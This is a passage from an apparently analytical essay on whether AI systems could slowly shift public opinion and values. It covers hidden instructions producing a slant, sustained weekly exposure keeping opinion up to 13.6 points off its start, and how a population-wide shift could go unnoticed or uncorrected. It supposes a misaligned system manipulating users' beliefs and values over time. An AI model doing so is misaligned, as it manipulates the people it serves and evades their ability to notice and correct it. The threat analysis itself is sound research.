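The influence would have to push in the same direction for years. Researchers have shown that a hidden instruction of a sentence or two can produce a steady slant, but people chose that slant, so the experiments provide no evidence about whether a system would adopt and maintain one by itself. The slant would also have to survive the frequent replacement of models, because its effects can't build up if the next version reverses it. Two OpenAI models released in the same year gave quite different verdicts on pushing a stranger off a bridge.

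The change would also have to last, but repeated exposure could sustain it even if no single shift were permanent. In the first row of the table, every shift fades, yet opinion stays up to 13.6 points from where it started for as long as the weekly exposure continues. A misaligned system would therefore not need to convince anyone permanently if people kept using it, though they could end the effect by switching the system off or replacing it.

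For a shift to last across a population, attempts to correct it would also have to fail. Immediate correction worked in the experiments on conspiracy theories, but a society would first have to notice the shift. That could be difficult if nearly everyone used similar models, because there would be no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers can still look for a slant in the models' outputs without waiting to see it in people.

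A change in values might be harder to correct than a false belief, even after people notice the change. Someone who thinks aircraft are spraying chemicals can learn how contrails form, but a person who has come to rank loyalty above fairness will judge that change by the new ranking and may see nothing to correct.
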